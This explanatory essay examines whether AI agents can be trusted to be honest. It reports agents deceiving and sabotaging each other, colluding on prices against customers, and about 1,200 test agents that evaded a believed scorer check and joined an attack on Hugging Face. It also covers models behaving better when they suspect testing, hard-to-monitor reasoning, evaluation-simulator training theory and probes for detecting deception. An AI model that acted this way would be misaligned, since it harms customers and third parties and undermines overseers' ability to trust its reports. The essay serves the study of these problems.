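The second experiment gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew something the others did not, and together these private facts favoured the better option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

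No agent in the second experiment had a reason to lie. The groups failed because agents did not share what only they knew, or because the others preferred to stay with the apparent consensus. Making agents more sceptical would help them against the lying scout but could make them even less willing to listen to a lone dissenter. Anthropic points out that people manage this trade-off with institutions such as courts and peer review, whereas AI agents enter a market "with no reputation to lose".

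Agreement among copies is also weaker evidence than agreement among people. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a piece of their work. If copies are this similar, three of them may agree because they all made the same mistake, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than gossip from people who repeat each other.

### Copies with conflicting tasks

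Anthropic also tested what happens when copies of a model have different goals. It assigned three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other.

Although the agents were copies of the same model, they were not honest with each other when their tasks conflicted. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Some disguised their own programs as another agent's.

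Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and the way the conflicts ended depended on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had first won by force. Agents that reached a truce often explained their instructions to each other and apologised.

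Even a truce could involve manoeuvring. In one run, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a speed test to decide which language to use. It thought its own language would probably win, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be seen choosing a measure that suited it. The others accepted the test, lost and gave up their original tasks. The agent could get its way without lying by keeping quiet about why it liked the test.

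### How 1,200 agents treated each other's claims

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. It was written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

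Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete, so they looked for a way to cheat, and soon found one that would produce the right answers. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and would disqualify them. They spent most of the next few days trying to get round this check, although OpenAI had not set one up and the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

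The agents got the mistaken belief from their reading of a paper about the test and repeated it to newcomers. It may have lasted partly because it was hard to check. An agent's run ended once it submitted its answer, so it could not easily tell the others what had happened. Agents sometimes tested claims that were easier to check. One agent confirmed another's method of finding the answers by comparing the result with a real one, and another reproduced a discovery about Hugging Face before hundreds of agents acted on it.

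The false belief also led agents to give each other bad advice. Some agents tried to recruit others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of completing their tasks. One recruiter told an agent that it had nothing to lose, because it was already certain to be disqualified, and that the experiment could save hundreds of others. If the recruiter believed this, it was honest but wrong. Several agents lost their runs in such experiments.

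Agents also warned each other about risks. They advised newcomers not to look at answers that might get them disqualified, and the agents behind one new technique told another agent not to rely on it yet because it was largely untested. Cooperation sometimes turned into conflict.

METR found that 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks. The rest may have refused or been busy with something else. Anderson, writing on the day METR published its report, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report the group or stop it.

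### Why the agents trusted each other

Shared aims explain much of this trust. The agents with impossible tasks all had the same goal, and a general way to cheat would have helped every one of them. An agent that misled the others would have gained nothing and made its own success less likely, so it had no reason to lie under the share-of-loss condition. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting tasks, copies with different goals did deceive each other, which fits this explanation. But that experiment used a different company's models, so the comparison is loose.

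Shared aims do not fully explain why some agents gave up their own chances. Many of these agents thought they had already failed or had little time left, so they had little to lose, but also little to gain. METR reports that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers".

That inclination may have come from training. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks that training agents to work as subagents, which carry out a coordinating agent's instructions, played an important part. An agent trained this way might treat a stranger's request like an instruction from its coordinator. METR's findings are compatible with this. One agent became a leading coordinator, and 9 of 30 agents METR picked at random had received assignments that could be traced back to it.

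Anthropic's models have also coordinated without permission, in a less serious incident. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training and that confirming this would help show where the behaviour comes from. Comparing otherwise similar models with and without subagent training would be a more direct test.

Some agents may have just copied their peers. One reasoned that it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it". Anderson cautions that agents would probably not have found the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' example may therefore have helped them justify cheating more than it led them to cheat.

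The agents may also have needed less trust than it appears. Most of them were probably similar enough to reach the same conclusion from the same paper, so an agent that heard about the scorer's supposed check may have agreed because it would have inferred the check anyway. This would make a shared false belief harder to correct than a lie. Comparing a liar's report with an honest one can expose the lie, but here the honest reports would all have contained the same mistake.

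These explanations can all be true at once, and none requires the agents to value honesty. But they predict different behaviour if circumstances change. Agents that cooperate because they share aims should start to mislead each other once their aims conflict, whereas agents that defer out of habit might keep believing a peer that is deceiving them.

### Honest with each other, dishonest with others

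The agents in the July incident shared useful information with each other while trying to convince the scorer that they had completed their tasks properly. Their honesty with each other made them better at deceiving the scorer, because each agent could build on what the others had learned.

A similar pattern appeared when Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell the same goods. Each agent was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. They could cooperate at their customers' expense without lying to anyone.

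These incentives explain why agents can be honest within their group but lie to outsiders. Suppose ten agents share equally in whatever they gain or lose. The share-of-loss condition discourages them from lying to each other. But if a lie to a customer gains the group 30 and makes the customer lose 100, each agent gains 3 and bears none of the customer's loss. Training that rewards the group's total gain would encourage such a lie.

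Even if training agents together can make them honest with each other, as optimists believe, they may still deceive people. To make them honest with people too, the training would have to count the losses of the people they deceive, or include people who can discover lies and refuse to deal with the liar again.

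## What trust in an AI can rest on

Someone who relies on an AI's reports may think that honesty serves the AI's aims, or that the AI values honesty. These beliefs need different evidence and can turn out wrong in different circumstances.

### Interests and values

The political scientist Russell Hardin described trust as "encapsulated interest". On his account, one person trusts another because she thinks he has his own reasons to take her interests into account, usually because he wants the relationship to continue. A partner trusts a scout in this sense if it knows that the scout would lose more by being caught in a lie than it would gain from the lie.

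The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance. People can rely on someone's habits or fear of punishment, but in Baier's sense they trust someone only if they rely on that person's goodwill. If that goodwill fails, they feel betrayed and not just disappointed. A partner that relies on a scout's taste for honesty is closer to Baier's case than to Hardin's, although a scout could refuse to lie to someone without wishing them well.

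To trust an AI in Hardin's sense, people need to know its incentives and whether those incentives will last. Trust based on its values is harder to justify, because an AI that values honesty and one that is honest only out of self-interest behave alike as long as honesty serves their interests. Evidence about an AI's incentives or values could come from its training, record or internal states.

### Training an AI to report what it believes

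Developers would like to reward an AI for honest answers, but they can't tell which answers are honest. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from whoever is asking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalized it mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

In a causal influence diagram, arrows show how variables affect each other. Some variables describe the world, one is the agent's decision and another is its reward. Arrows into the decision come from whatever the agent can observe. In one example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, and the developers can't directly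 reward the AI for being right about sunshine.

One diagram represents the world, and a second represents the agent's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable based on its observations. An AI that thinks sunshine is 60% likely is therefore honest if it answers "sunny", even if it doesn't mention its doubts.

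If evaluators always know the truth, rewarding correct answers also encourages honesty, because an agent is most likely to be correct when it says what it believes. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen and earns a reward for every call that a perfect video review confirms. His best strategy is to call what he believes, even though the linesmen sometimes mislead him.

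Random mistakes by evaluators don't necessarily change this, but predictable ones do. Suppose a programmer who checks an AI's verdicts on code misses a certain kind of bug 80% of the time. An AI that spots the bug gets the reward 80% of the time if it calls the code correct and 20% of the time if it calls it faulty, so training teaches it to lie. If the programmer instead misjudged 20% of all code at random, the honest answer would earn the reward 80% of the time. Friedl and colleagues proved that if evaluators make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the maximum reward is an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would judge true.

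Their impossibility theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes at all during training:

| Code | What the agent believes | What the programmer would conclude | Honest agent's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious bug | faulty | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| Subtle bug | faulty | correct | faulty | correct |

If training includes only the first two kinds of code, both agents give the same answers and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only on code with subtle bugs, which they first see after training. Feedback on behaviour therefore cannot guarantee that an agent is honest, even if all the feedback is correct.

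A proper scoring rule does not solve this problem, because it encourages honesty only when someone rewards the report. An AI usually gets no reward for its answers after training. Its honesty then depends on what it learned to aim at, so developers need something closer to a value than to an incentive.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that evaluators are wrong in some situation outside training. If they were right everywhere, a simulator would always give true answers. Developers could add difficult cases to the training, but this helps only if evaluators can judge them correctly. Otherwise the training includes the evaluators' mistakes, and an agent that can predict those mistakes learns to be dishonest.

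A more debatable assumption is that when several agents would earn the same reward, training may produce any of them. Real training methods may favour some over others. An honest agent only has to understand the code, while a simulator must also predict the programmer, so a method that favours simpler agents might favour honesty. But a language model has already learned a lot about human judgement from its training text, which may make simulation easy. The theorem shows that training cannot be guaranteed to produce an honest agent, but it does not show how likely each outcome is.

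Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, and that the AI is never mistaken about what it observes. It is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's picture of the world, so dropping the assumption of shared variables would probably make the problem harder. Some of the supporting results, though not the impossibility theorem itself, also require that the agent's answer affect only its reward, which excludes forecasts that change what they predict.

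The theorem leaves room for developers to base their feedback on the agent's internal states as well as its answers.

### How often models contradict their own beliefs

MASK, the test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral answers, counts contradictions and not mere falsehoods. Anthropic's Claude models have scored much higher than the leading models of early 2025 did, according to hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) give figures for other models:

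| Model | Honesty on MASK | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | hugobowne |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% | hugobowne |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% | hugobowne |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.6% | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* |
| Code World Model | about 45% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |

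The testers used different set-ups, so small differences mean little. Anthropic has also released newer models since. Some MASK questions don't require the tester to find out what a model believes. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that some prompts give the model the facts privately and then encourage it to mislead a user about them.

Other tests count false statements whether or not the model believes them. Anthropic gave models 500 prompts that called for tools they did not have, and 500 that referred to missing files or contained unfilled blanks. In one such test, Mythos Preview avoided inventing what was missing 84.8% of the time. A model that describes a file it never received may be lying, or it may have failed to notice that the file was missing. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 overestimates how new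 minor variations on existing work are. If the model believes its estimates, they are honest mistakes. A user who acts on a false statement suffers whether it was a lie or a mistake, so a high MASK score is not enough to make a model's statements reliable.

It is also uncertain how well MASK predicts behaviour elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the test on 12 models that process both images and text, and found no significant relationship between their scores and how often they won as impostors in a game of deception. But with only 12 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant, and the game measures skill at deceiving as well as willingness.

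Models may also behave better when they think someone is testing them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

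### What a record means for an AI agent

A record of real dealings avoids some of the weaknesses of tests, but only if it describes the agent that the next customer will meet. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, list eight conditions that reputation systems depend on and argue that agents built on language models fail to meet them:

| What reputation needs | Why an AI agent may lack it |
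|---|---|
| An identity that lasts | Its operator can replace the model behind the name |
| Past behaviour that predicts future behaviour | A new prompt or an update can change how it acts |
| Repeated dealings with the same agent | Another copy may handle the next task |
| Memory on both sides | Its operator can erase or edit what it remembers |
| Behaviour that others can observe | It may act differently when it thinks nobody is watching |
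| Penalties that matter to the agent | Losing trust does not change the underlying model |
| Names that are costly to replace | A new copy with a new name costs almost nothing |
| Learning from what happens to others | Each agent may see only its own conversations |

An AI agent's record can stay informative when the agent is copied. If 1,000 copies with the same model, instructions and tools each complete 10 tasks, a customer has 10,000 tasks as evidence about the next copy. But someone could copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and profit from its resemblance to the original, which Hu and colleagues call "fork laundering".

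Copying an AI also weakens the incentive to be honest. If 1,000 copies share one reputation and each cares only about its own results, each bears a thousandth of the loss when one is caught lying. By the share-of-loss condition, a copy that gains 4 from a lie then finds it worthwhile unless the copies together lose at least 4,000.

Updates can also change a model's behavior without users knowing. According to the Russian-language report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), Anthropic secretly limited Fable 5's help with some requests about developing advanced AI during the first two days after its launch in June 2026. The possible methods included changing prompts and adjusting the model's internal states. The limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic ended the practice on 10 June, and a company representative later called it a mistake.

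If an agent has completed 1,000 tasks without lying, its record suggests that it lies in fewer than about 0.3% of its tasks. But if a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has since produced a version that lies in 5% of tasks, that possibility alone raises the expected rate of lying to at least 0.5%. A longer record of the old version would not reduce that figure.

Copying also helps agents escape a bad reputation. Where agents can take new names for free, Friedman and Resnick proposed making newcomers wait for the benefits of trust. A scout that can work for only one partner at a time loses those benefits while it waits. A program could run spare copies under other names that finish waiting while the original is still earning, so it would lose little by switching names. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a large deposit for each identity could make this unprofitable, but the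 threat of losing money would then replace reputation as the reason to be honest.

One proposal is to use cryptography to tie an agent's name to its exact model, prompt, tools and memory, so that any change would reset its reputation. It is difficult to prove which code a machine is running, and the proposal also leaves open how large a change must be to trigger a reset. An agent's memory may change in every conversation, so a strict rule would prevent it from building a reputation, while a loose one might miss an important change.

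### What an agent has to lose

People suffer when others exclude them, and they remember it. Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents do not learn from penalties this way, because using a model does not change its parameters. An agent may express regret if its instructions mention a past punishment, but it stops when that text is deleted. The researchers conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents, and that people should monitor and restrict them instead.

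This conclusion is too strong. In the game-theory models, an agent only has to foresee that a lie will reduce its future payoff, and care about that payoff. It does not need to suffer or even learn from a penalty. Most of the reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment behaved this way, but the experimenters had given them a long-term goal, fixed names and a shared record. Hu and colleagues similarly note that RepuNet, an experimental reputation system for AI agents, worked under stable identities and configurations. Reputation may therefore work on a platform that enforces these conditions, even if it fails among anonymous agents on the open internet.

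An agent's operator may also have more to lose than the agent. Like AI agents, companies have no bodies, but their reputations matter because owners, managers and staff suffer when customers leave. Hu and colleagues accept that reputation can work this way for today's services with identifiable operators, but they expect it to weaken as agents delegate work to other agents, and to fail for agents that nobody controls. Where there is an operator, the customer is relying on the operator's interest in being trusted, which gives the operator little reason to prevent lies that customers will never discover.

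### Reading a model's internal states

An honest agent and an evaluation simulator can give the same answers for different reasons, so inspecting their internal computations might reveal a difference that their behaviour does not. One method uses a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception by Llama-3.3-70B. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests.

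The probe detects deception far better than people do when they judge strangers, but most of its alarms would still be false if deception were rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. The probe would catch at most 99 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

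Such a probe looks for signs of deception and does not reveal what the model believes. It might show that the scout is lying without showing where the scout thinks the food is. Researchers could train a different probe to separate statements the model believes from those it doesn't, but they would need examples with known answers. A probe that tracked what people would judge true could fit all those examples too, which brings back the problem in Friedl and colleagues' theorem.

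Researchers can also change a model's internal states. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that adjusting these states while Llama-3.3-70B answered raised its MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2% at best. This suggests that the adjusted states affect whether the model is honest. The method makes honest answers more common, but it doesn't show which answers are honest.

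If developers reward a model whenever a probe finds no deception, they reward both honesty and deception that the probe cannot detect. The probe's results are therefore better evidence if developers use it only to check the model and not to train it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of deception. This check may be getting less useful. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's.

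### When an AI has to trust people

An AI also has trouble verifying what people tell it. Its developers control its training and much of what it reads, and they routinely test it with invented scenarios.

Suppose a company offers to pay an AI for revealing that its goals differ from the company's. The AI gains 3 if the offer is real and loses 10 if it is a test, perhaps because the developers then retrain it. It should accept only if it thinks the offer is at least 77% likely to be real. If the company runs 99 tests for every real offer, the AI should refuse even a real offer that would have benefited both sides.

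In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes three policies that could each work alone or with the others:

- Companies do not lie to AIs about deals, or stage false offers that closely resemble the deals they may later want to make. These might include paying an AI to reveal its goals or to do its best in a test of its abilities.
- Companies choose a particular string of characters, the "honesty string", and never lie to an AI in any conversation where they have included it.
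- Companies compensate AIs that suffer harm by helping people, especially if people deceived them. An AI could then act on an offer without being sure that it was real.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into a policy for an imaginary company. The company puts a pair of tags around each statement it guarantees to be honest. Only designated staff may use the tags, and filters remove them from everyone else's messages. The company trains its models to recognise the tags, logs every authorised use and publishes a quarterly report. It also saves the models and the records of deceptive tests so it can pay compensation later.

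The policy has two exceptions. False statements may appear between tags in the text a model first learns from, because that text may include public discussion of the tags. The company may also test a model with false tagged statements if the model has to withstand every possible input, but it must first train the model not to trust the tags.

Typing a tag takes no effort, so an AI should believe tagged statements only if false ones are rare. In the example above, if the company makes ten genuine tagged offers and two false ones get past the filters, 83% of tagged offers are genuine and the AI should accept. If four false ones get through, only 71% are genuine and it should refuse.

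The AI cannot count the false offers itself. A cryptographic signature might not help, because a model would probably need outside tools to check it, which the company could tamper with. Both proposals therefore recommend announcing the policy publicly and early, so that later models can learn about it from online discussion. A capable model might recognise that so much ordinary conversation would be hard to fake. The discussion works like a costly signal only if faking it would be too difficult or expensive for the company.

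### Objections to honesty policies

Redwood Research argues that its proposal would still let developers run most tests that deceive AIs to find out whether they are dangerous, including those that offer an AI a false chance to seize power. Developers would mainly have to stop offering AIs deals they do not intend to keep. For example, they could not repeat an experiment from a study of "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to hide bad behaviour. The researchers made an offer resembling a deal and did not follow through when the model confessed.

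It is also hard to define which tests resemble a deal too closely, because many ordinary tasks benefit both sides. Finnveden tried to write a more precise rule but couldn't find a good one. People outside the company can make false offers too, particularly if they can retrain the model.

Forethought acknowledges that keeping a model aware of the policy could distract it from users' requests. It could also make tests easier for the model to recognise, which is already a problem with some models, and it would rule out experiments in which a model does not know that it is an AI. The draft therefore lets the company create versions of a model that do not know about the policy, but generally forbids making false offers of cooperation to these versions.

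Like a scout's record, a company's record may be weak evidence when the stakes are high. A company that has kept many small promises to AIs might still lie to one that it feared would seize power. Compensation would not solve this, because companies would have to cap it, as Finnveden accepts. He doubts that any deal would do much to restrain an AI likely to succeed in taking over.

There are few examples so far. In one experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal whether it objected to its training, and he kept his main promises. But the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained Claude, and Finnveden recommends warning the model in future offers that only the promises themselves are certain to be true.
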